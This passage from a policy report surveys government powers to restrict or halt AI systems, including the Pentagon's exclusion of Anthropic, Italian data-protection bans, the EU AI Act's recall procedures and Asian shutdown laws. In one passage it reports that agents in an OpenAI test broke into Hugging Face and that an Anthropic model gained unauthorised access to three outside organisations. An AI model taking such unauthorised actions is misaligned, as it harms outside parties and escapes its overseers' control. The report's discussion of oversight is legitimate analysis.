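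Critics also expect longer-term harm to American developers. Maldonado argues that foreign buyers now know Washington can cut off an American model without warning, which makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive because no US authority can recall them. Five senators made a similar point in a letter to the administration on 3 August. The argument is plausible, but Maldonado gives no figures for customers who switched, and many may have decided that a nineteen-day interruption did not justify changing suppliers.

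The shutdown may have prevented some misuse. If Anthropic's tests are right, it had almost no benefit against the technique in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have used another model. But while it lasted, the shutdown protected against jailbreaks of Fable 5 that nobody had reported yet.

### Export controls on AI since July 2026

Commerce does not appear to have sent a similar letter about any other model by early December 2026, but these letters are confidential, so one could exist. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This led some observers to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

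The June order to Anthropic still serves as a threat to other developers. Kessler told the House committee that any company tempted to skip the voluntary process in the June executive order now knows that BIS has "tools" at its disposal to restrict its models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote access in November, but only to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in another country's data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

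This rule has a firmer legal footing than the June letter because it requires a licence to ship or transfer a chip, a physical object that someone can plainly export. Remote use matters only as the chip's intended purpose, so BIS does not have to treat remote use itself as an export. BIS could not easily write the same kind of rule for a hosted model, because the provider does not ship the model to its users.

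## Shutting a product out of public contracts, national networks and app stores

A government can restrict access to an AI system without shutting it down. It can refuse to buy the system, block it inside the country, or forbid app stores and hosting companies from carrying it. The developer may lose many customers, but it keeps the model and can still serve everyone else.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

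American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with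 a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

The Department of War formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two letters on 4 March. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that each letter relied on a different statute and that Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

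| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from work on its national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
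| Necessary finding | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who may respond; in urgent cases this can wait until afterwards |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

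Neither statute itself disables a product. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not have removed them itself, because it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the department's systems.

### Why two courts disagreed

That evidence undermined the government's original case. A four-page Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer, government lawyers had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

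Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier a saboteur. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, and concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

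Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. On the constitutional question, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

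The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. An American contractor fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive, which the difference in wording does not explain.

The majority's factual examples look weaker beside the California record. The one set of refusals discussed there, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked questions about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but the company's chief executive told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority's concern about unpredictability is stronger, though it applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court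 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao at the May hearing calling the technology "a fundamental black box". If all large models are black boxes, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing to sign.

The ruling therefore matters to any AI company that wants to limit what the military does with its product. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon's best answer is that a buyer needs to know a product will work in a crisis. That is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker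 reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their own work for the department.

### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The court had not answered by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

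For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, but other agencies cannot enforce the president's ban. Those agencies can still stop buying Claude for ordinary reasons, so Anthropic's victory in California does not guarantee it any contracts.

The exclusion under section 4713 also stayed in force throughout the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused to suspend it in April, although the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". Lin had blocked the wider measures on 26 March. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about those measures, and one partner had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures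 would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Chinese models in federal contract work

Excluding a supplier from public contracts is harder when its models can be used without buying anything from it. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including one to bar such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendation has no legal force. Several agencies already restrict certain Chinese AI platforms, but private companies may lawfully use them, according to CDO Magazine. A bill described in The Washington Times (2025) would have done part of what the report recommends by creating a public list of AI systems that federal agencies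 could not adopt, with exceptions for uses such as research and counterterrorism. A company could have left the list by showing that it was free of a foreign adversary's influence.

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concedes that a model is harder to find than telecoms equipment, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

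The rental platform Airbnb, one of the companies that the committees investigated, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, which the committees also investigated, both said that they had no contract with a Chinese developer and had paid none. An investigator looking for payments to China would therefore find nothing, so a ban would have to rely on contractors' own accounts of what is in their software. This is presumably why the report also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components.

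Removal would also take time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model. That model was embedded in a larger system, so the estimate may not apply to simpler cases, but a ban without a transition period would immediately put some contractors in breach.

### Italy's orders under data-protection law

Italy has used data-protection law to close its market to AI services. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. The authority needs evidence of a breach of data-protection law but does not have to show that the model is dangerous. A chatbot must process what people type to answer them, so in practice the ban prevents it from serving them.

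The Italian authority, the Garante, first used this power against a chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot was Replika, an AI companion from the American company Luka. The Garante was concerned about children because the app had no working age check and gave some replies unsuitable for them. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

On 30 March 2023, the Garante issued a similar order against OpenAI. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no valid legal basis for training on it, that some of ChatGPT's answers about real people were false, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using the service. A leak of some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier had added to the concern. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

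In April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do before it could return:

- publish a clear explanation of how it used data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- give people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and to have false information about them corrected or erased;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead; and
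- ask Italian users to confirm their age, with a proper age-verification system to follow.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. None of the conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain the model. In December 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million over the same affair. This penalty changed the service less than the temporary ban had, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

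The method depends on the company wanting to stay in the market. In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante considered the reply wholly inadequate, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and on 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it. The Garante had little leverage because DeepSeek had no Italian office it could fine and had not asked to return.

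### The Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

A government can also have internet companies block a service without the provider's cooperation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in this way in January 2026 after users had it produce sexualised images of real women and children.

Indonesia's communications ministry acted first, on 10 January. Its 2020 rules require online services to keep prohibited content off their platforms and allow the ministry to cut off those that do not. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, had already sent two notices to xAI and to X, the social network through which many people use Grok. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, but the regulator wanted safeguards that would prevent them.

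Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X told the regulator that it had added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, based on written commitments from X, and reserved the right to block Grok again.

The blocks were easy to get round. Malaysia's worked through the domain name system, which looks up a website's network address from its name, so users could evade it by switching to a different lookup service. Grok also remained available to some people inside X, which neither government blocked. The blocks still put pressure on the companies, but X was under investigation in several other countries over the same images, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the two blocks.

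### The TikTok law

In April 2024, the United States passed a law aimed at the video app TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. The *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok through an app store, or to host it, in the United States. The ban would start on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the American business. Users could legally keep the app, but an app store or hosting company risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it helped to reach TikTok. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

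The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, with no dissents. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech, but found that stopping China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans was a good reason for it and was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. They also found that the law went no further than it needed to, because TikTok could continue under another owner. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not base its decision on this argument. It stressed that its ruling was narrow.

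TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and repeated the instruction until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until mid-February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

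### Applying the TikTok law to a foreign AI service

The president can extend the law to other apps under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if those apps have more than a million monthly users and let people view content made by other users. In an ordinary chatbot, each user sees only their own conversations, so the law's definition probably doesn't cover DeepSeek's app. If so, Congress would have to change the definition or pass a new law to cover it.

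The Court's reasoning about data would apply well to a chatbot that runs on Chinese servers. People tell chatbots about their health, finances and work, which may be more revealing than the videos they watch. A foreign owner could also avoid a ban by selling the service, as ByteDance did. But the Court gave heavy weight to TikTok's size, so the case for banning a chatbot with a few million American users would be weaker.

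The same reasoning hardly applies to a Chinese model on an American company's servers. The House committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, IANS reports. The remaining concern is that the model itself might be biased or contain hidden flaws. A ban on those grounds could look like a ban on the content of the model's output, the kind of justification the Court avoided relying on. Selling the developer would not help either, because the downloaded copies would stay the same.

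### VPN users and downloaded models

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so the user appears to be there. Whether this gets around a measure depends on who must comply with it.

| Measure | Someone using a VPN | Someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from public contracts | Still in breach, if a contractor uses the service for excluded work | In breach if the exclusion covers the model, but hard to detect |
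| Ban on processing personal data | Can often get in, because the company cannot tell where the user is | Outside an order against the developer |
| Network block | Gets through | Unaffected |
| Ban on app stores and hosting | Can reach servers abroad, and may get the app from a foreign store | Can keep the copy, but may find it harder to get a new one |

Only the procurement rules bind the organisation that uses the system. A contractor that runs a banned model on its own computers breaches its contract, even if nobody notices. The other measures bind a supplier or a carrier, and a user who has downloaded a model no longer needs either. When the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, for example, the weights of its R1 model were already free to download. An Italian firm could run R1 on its own server without sending DeepSeek any data. The firm would be responsible for complying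 with the GDPR, and the Garante would need a separate order to stop it.

A law modelled on the TikTok statute could forbid American websites to host the weights of a particular model. This would make new copies less convenient to obtain, and companies that take legal advice would probably avoid them. But a foreign website could offer the same files just as easily.

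## Withdrawal, recall and suspension under AI statutes in Europe and Asia

Italy's bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek relied on a data-protection law that does not mention chatbots. Several newer laws give authorities powers specifically over AI. The EU AI Act has the most detailed procedure, while Vietnam, South Korea and China have shorter provisions, some of which officials could use faster. Together these laws are six of the seven instruments with binding stop provisions in Perez's survey.

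The two main measures in the EU's AI Act are withdrawal and recall, both defined in Article 3. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means that a system deployers already have is returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

Suppose that in 2028 a French company launches a program that ranks job applications. Sixty employers use it, and a reseller offers it to others. If an authority orders a withdrawal, the reseller has to stop, but the employers can keep using the program. If the authority orders a recall, the employers lose it too. How hard a recall is to carry out depends on where the program runs. If the company hosts it, it may only have to close the employers' accounts. If the employers have installed it on their own computers, the company has to get each of them to stop using it. Neither order requires the company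 to delete the program, so it can fix the fault and sell it again.

### How a national authority removes a system

Each EU country has market-surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. Under Article 79, an authority must examine an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Say that rejected applicants complain that the French program marks down women who have taken career breaks. The case would go like this:

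1. The authority evaluates whether the program complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct the fault, withdraw the program or recall it, with a deadline of at most fifteen working days.
3. If the company does too little, the authority itself must restrict or ban the program in France, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the European Commission and the other EU countries.
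4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries have to act against the program too.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. Its decision either obliges every country to restrict the program or makes France lift the measure.

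The company must also fix every copy it has supplied in the EU, so a French order can help applicants in Belgium before any Belgian official has looked at the case.

The limit of fifteen working days applies to the company, while the authority has no fixed deadline for its evaluation. The company also has a right to be heard under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market-surveillance regulation, which normally gives it at least ten working days to respond before the authority imposes a measure. The authority can skip this step in an emergency. Otherwise, a recall could take five weeks on top of the evaluation.

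Two other articles make it harder for providers to avoid the procedure. Under Article 80, the authority can check a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk and is therefore exempt from most of the Act's requirements. The provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system on purpose. Under Article 83, the authority can have a high-risk system withdrawn or recalled if the provider does not supply missing paperwork, such as technical documentation or an entry in the EU's database. The authority does not have to show that the system has harmed anyone. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, authorities use the equivalent procedures in the laws on those products, where such procedures exist.

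### A system that complies but is still dangerous

Under Article 82, an authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must then require the provider to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The French program, for example, might pass its bias tests but still reject people who describe a disability in words the testers never tried.

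The article does not mention withdrawal or recall, but its wording seems broad enough to include them if no milder measure would work. Companies have more reason to worry about this power than any other, because they cannot know in advance exactly what it requires. As checks on the power, the Act requires the authority to consult the public bodies that protect fundamental rights before acting, and the Commission to review every such measure.

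Perez notes that a measure against a compliant AI system has a weaker effect across the EU than one against a system that breaks the rules. If the Commission approves a measure against a rule-breaking system, every EU country has to act against it, but if the system is compliant, the Commission can only propose further steps. A compliant system that France considers too dangerous to use could therefore stay on sale in Belgium.

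### Which dates the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation amending the EU AI Act, postponed many of the Act's requirements but not the powers to enforce them. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the Act's text.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
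| National powers over systems (Articles 79 to 83) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| "Stop" button and deployer's duty to suspend, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, an authority can open a case under Article 79 but has few rules to enforce. It can act against a system used for a banned practice, such as social scoring, or one that breaks the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that does not tell people they are talking to a machine. A recital to the Act, reproduced on SpringLex (2024), lists these two groups and high-risk systems as the targets of the procedure. The requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply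 yet, so there are practically no systems to which authorities can apply Article 82.

The postponement will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before the new start date only once their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If the French company had launched its program in November 2027 and then left the design alone, no authority could recall it for lacking a stop button. Companies thus have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

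### The stop button and the duty to suspend

Even a fast case under Article 79 is too slow to stop harm that is already happening. For that, the Act relies on companies. Providers must build a "stop" button into high-risk systems under Article 14, and deployers have a duty to suspend use under Article 26(5). That duty applies even if the deployer is following the instructions for use, and the deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

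In the example, a personnel manager at one of the sixty employers could press the button within seconds. This would protect people who apply to that employer, but the other fifty-nine would go on using the program. The authority cannot press the button itself. Its closest power is to order a recall, which a company would still have to carry out.

It makes sense to leave the immediate decision to the deployer, which usually sees the problem first and knows what a sudden halt would disrupt. A hospital can judge better than a ministry whether to turn off a triage system during a night shift. But the deployer also decides for itself whether it has enough reason to suspend the system, and stopping may cost it money.

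The Act coordinates the companies mainly by requiring them to notify one another, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Perez notes that a provider has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread infringements or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Responsibility can also move away from the company able to act. If the reseller in Lyon puts its own name on the program, it legally becomes the provider unless a contract allocates the duties differently. The French company may still run the servers, but its duty to the reseller is to provide information and technical access, mainly so that the reseller can show that the program complies. Perez sees this as a structural flaw, since the company with the duty to stop the system may be less able to do it. The two companies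 could solve the problem by contract if they do so before something goes wrong.

### Systems under the AI Office

The Omnibus also moved responsibility for some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude). It is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for systems used in areas such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure, and for systems that run on another company's model.

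ChatGPT clearly falls under the AI Office, because OpenAI builds it on its own models. If a Spanish authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office can order a withdrawal or recall, as a national authority can, but must first notify the authority responsible for the market concerned. Its decisions are public. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

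One decision for the whole EU should be quicker than 27, and Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data-protection cases. But enforcement now depends on one office, which Christoph considers understaffed. The article cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

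### The Commission's steps against a model

The measures described so far apply to AI systems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models themselves through the AI Office, and national authorities have no power over them. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents.

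The Commission can take these steps:

1. It talks to the developer. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". They began before August 2026 and continue alongside the formal powers.
2. It requests documents or other information under Article 91, with a deadline and a warning about fines.
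3. It evaluates the model under Article 92, either because the information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts.
4. It requests measures under Article 93. The developer may have to comply with a duty that it has neglected, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.
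5. It fines the developer under Article 101.

An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 governs how deep an evaluation can go. According to the law firm CMS, the draft would let the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. With access to the weights, outside experts could test the model without the developer's safeguards, which they could not do through a normal customer connection.

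The Commission does not always have to go through the steps in order. Before it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it needs a completed evaluation and a "serious and substantiated" concern about that risk. Withdrawal and recall are the harshest measures, but Article 93 requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation first, because EU courts require measures to be proportionate and would ask why it had not tried something milder.

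If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may also make that commitment binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle in the same way. Such a settlement seems more likely than a recall for any developer that wants to keep its European customers.

Many developers have already promised something similar. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta did not. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as necessary if they have not found its systemic risks acceptable. Perez notes that each company makes that judgment itself. The Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies some reason to sign the code and follow it.

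### When a company can refuse a "request"

Under Article 101, a company that refuses a measure the Commission requests can be fined for the refusal itself, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, OpenAI could in theory have said no when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says a company can also be fined solely for refusing to answer information requests, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation. Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for these cases, although Christoph gives it as 1%.

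The EU AI Act uses "request" differently for AI systems and models. To get information about a system, the AI Office can send a "simple request", which the company may ignore, or issue a binding decision. Article 91, which covers models, has no voluntary version, so a model's developer must supply what the Commission requests.

These requests are therefore orders in practice, but the only sanctions for ignoring them are financial. Articles 93 and 101 do not let the Commission switch off a model or have internet providers block it. They also do not clearly allow daily penalties. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to calculate the amount, but it lists only fines among the penalties that the Commission may impose. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If withdrawing its main product from the EU would cost more than that, the developer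 might prefer to pay the fine, at least until the Commission fined it again.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because Article 3 defines recall only for systems. With a hosted model, the developer would presumably have to cut off its European customers, including companies that had built products on the model. The recall would apply to the EU market, so the developer could keep offering the model everywhere else.

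A developer has considerably more protection than Anthropic had against the US export-control order in June. The rights in Article 18 of the market-surveillance regulation apply here too, so the Commission must give its reasons, explain how to appeal and normally hear the developer first. Before fining the developer, it must send its preliminary findings and show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the implementing regulation lets the developer respond in writing and see the case file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

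All this takes time, so in an emergency the Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgent measures. Nobody knows yet how readily the courts would accept that a threat from a model was urgent enough to qualify.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office titled them "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires an answer, so a developer that treated them as optional would have taken a risk.

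In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents that summer. In one, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

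Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market is one likely obstacle, because both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have the least power at the stage when developers know least about what a new model will do. The Commission could answer that a developer's duties to assess and reduce risks make little sense if they begin only at release.

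Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, so the Commission cannot yet fully enforce the rules against them.

The Commission does not appear to have requested a restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still asking the two companies questions. That is unsurprising after four months. The Commission opened several cases against large platforms soon after it began to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but none led to a fine in the first year.

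Politics may slow a recall further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Recalling an American company's main model would be a much bigger provocation. However, the Commission has obtained some access without using its powers. Anthropic agreed in June to give it access to Mythos after months of requests, before the Commission could have fined the company for refusing.

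### Vietnam, South Korea and China

The Asian laws are shorter than the EU's, and most give a public authority more direct power to stop an AI system or service. Perez reproduces the provisions in translation.

| Law | Who gives the order | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The competent state agencies | A serious incident | The system, through suspension or recall |
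| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 35 | The state authority for AI | A finding that an older system risks causing serious harm | The system, temporarily or for good |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The technology and the services that use it |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of the act, found in an investigation | The breach, which can mean the service |
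| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The relevant regulators | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | The service |
| China, human-like interaction measures (2026) | The relevant regulators | The same | The service; regulators can suspend new registrations earlier |

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and help. State agencies can order a suspension or recall "when necessary", whereas an EU authority acting under Article 79 must normally wait until the company has failed to act.

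Article 35 gives systems that were already running when the law took effect until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During this period, the authority can stop such a system because of what it might do, before any incident. This power is part of the transitional rules and seems to expire with them. The authority would then need a serious incident or some other legal basis, so in this respect it would have less power once the law fully applies than it has now.

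South Korea's emergency shutdown power dates from 2020, before the first popular chatbots. On paper, it is the fastest power in the table because an official can use it without an earlier incident or an investigation. If a hospital's AI system started sending the wrong doses to infusion pumps, for example, the health minister could ask the developer, the service provider or the hospital to shut it down, and whichever was asked would normally have to comply.

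The law does not specify which agency should act first or whom it should contact, and Perez doubts that a power this dispersed could work in a real emergency. One advantage is that whichever agency notices the danger can act without another's permission. But if the health and science ministries disagreed about the pumps, the hospital could receive conflicting instructions. The bigger problem is still that a company may not have built a shutdown function. The newer Framework Act on AI does not fix this, since it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision about funding research into it.

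The newer act, in force since January 2026, works more like ordinary regulation. The science ministry can investigate if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint, and the minister can then order the company to "cease or correct" the breach. For example, providers of "high-impact" AI must assign people to oversee it. A provider that has not done so might have to stop offering its system until it does. This process is slower than an emergency shutdown, but the company knows what it has to fix before it can resume.

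China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly control content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. If the provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue a warning, circulate criticism or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the circumstances are serious. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that regulators can go straight to suspension in serious cases. Several regulators share these powers, each acting under its own laws. The measures also direct the national internet regulator to enlist other bodies to act against services provided from abroad.

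The 2026 measures on human-like interaction, in force since 15 July, cover services such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop it without waiting for an order, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations, which keeps the problem from growing without cutting off existing users. They can then order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), even where someone's life or health has been harmed, so losing the service is a far greater threat to a large company.

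These measures are also unusual in considering users when a service ends. Providers must set security requirements for a shutdown in advance and notify users before shutting the service down. That is a sensible rule for a companion that someone may have talked to every day for a year. Notifying users first could conflict with the duty to stop quickly when there is a major security threat, and the provider would then have to decide how much warning to give.

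## Halts ordered by safety agencies and courts

The AI statutes in Europe and Asia are too new to have led to many halts. Most experience with halts comes from aircraft and cars, where safety agencies have stopped whole fleets within days and then had to decide when to let them operate again. Courts can also order a halt, but they usually require more proof.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

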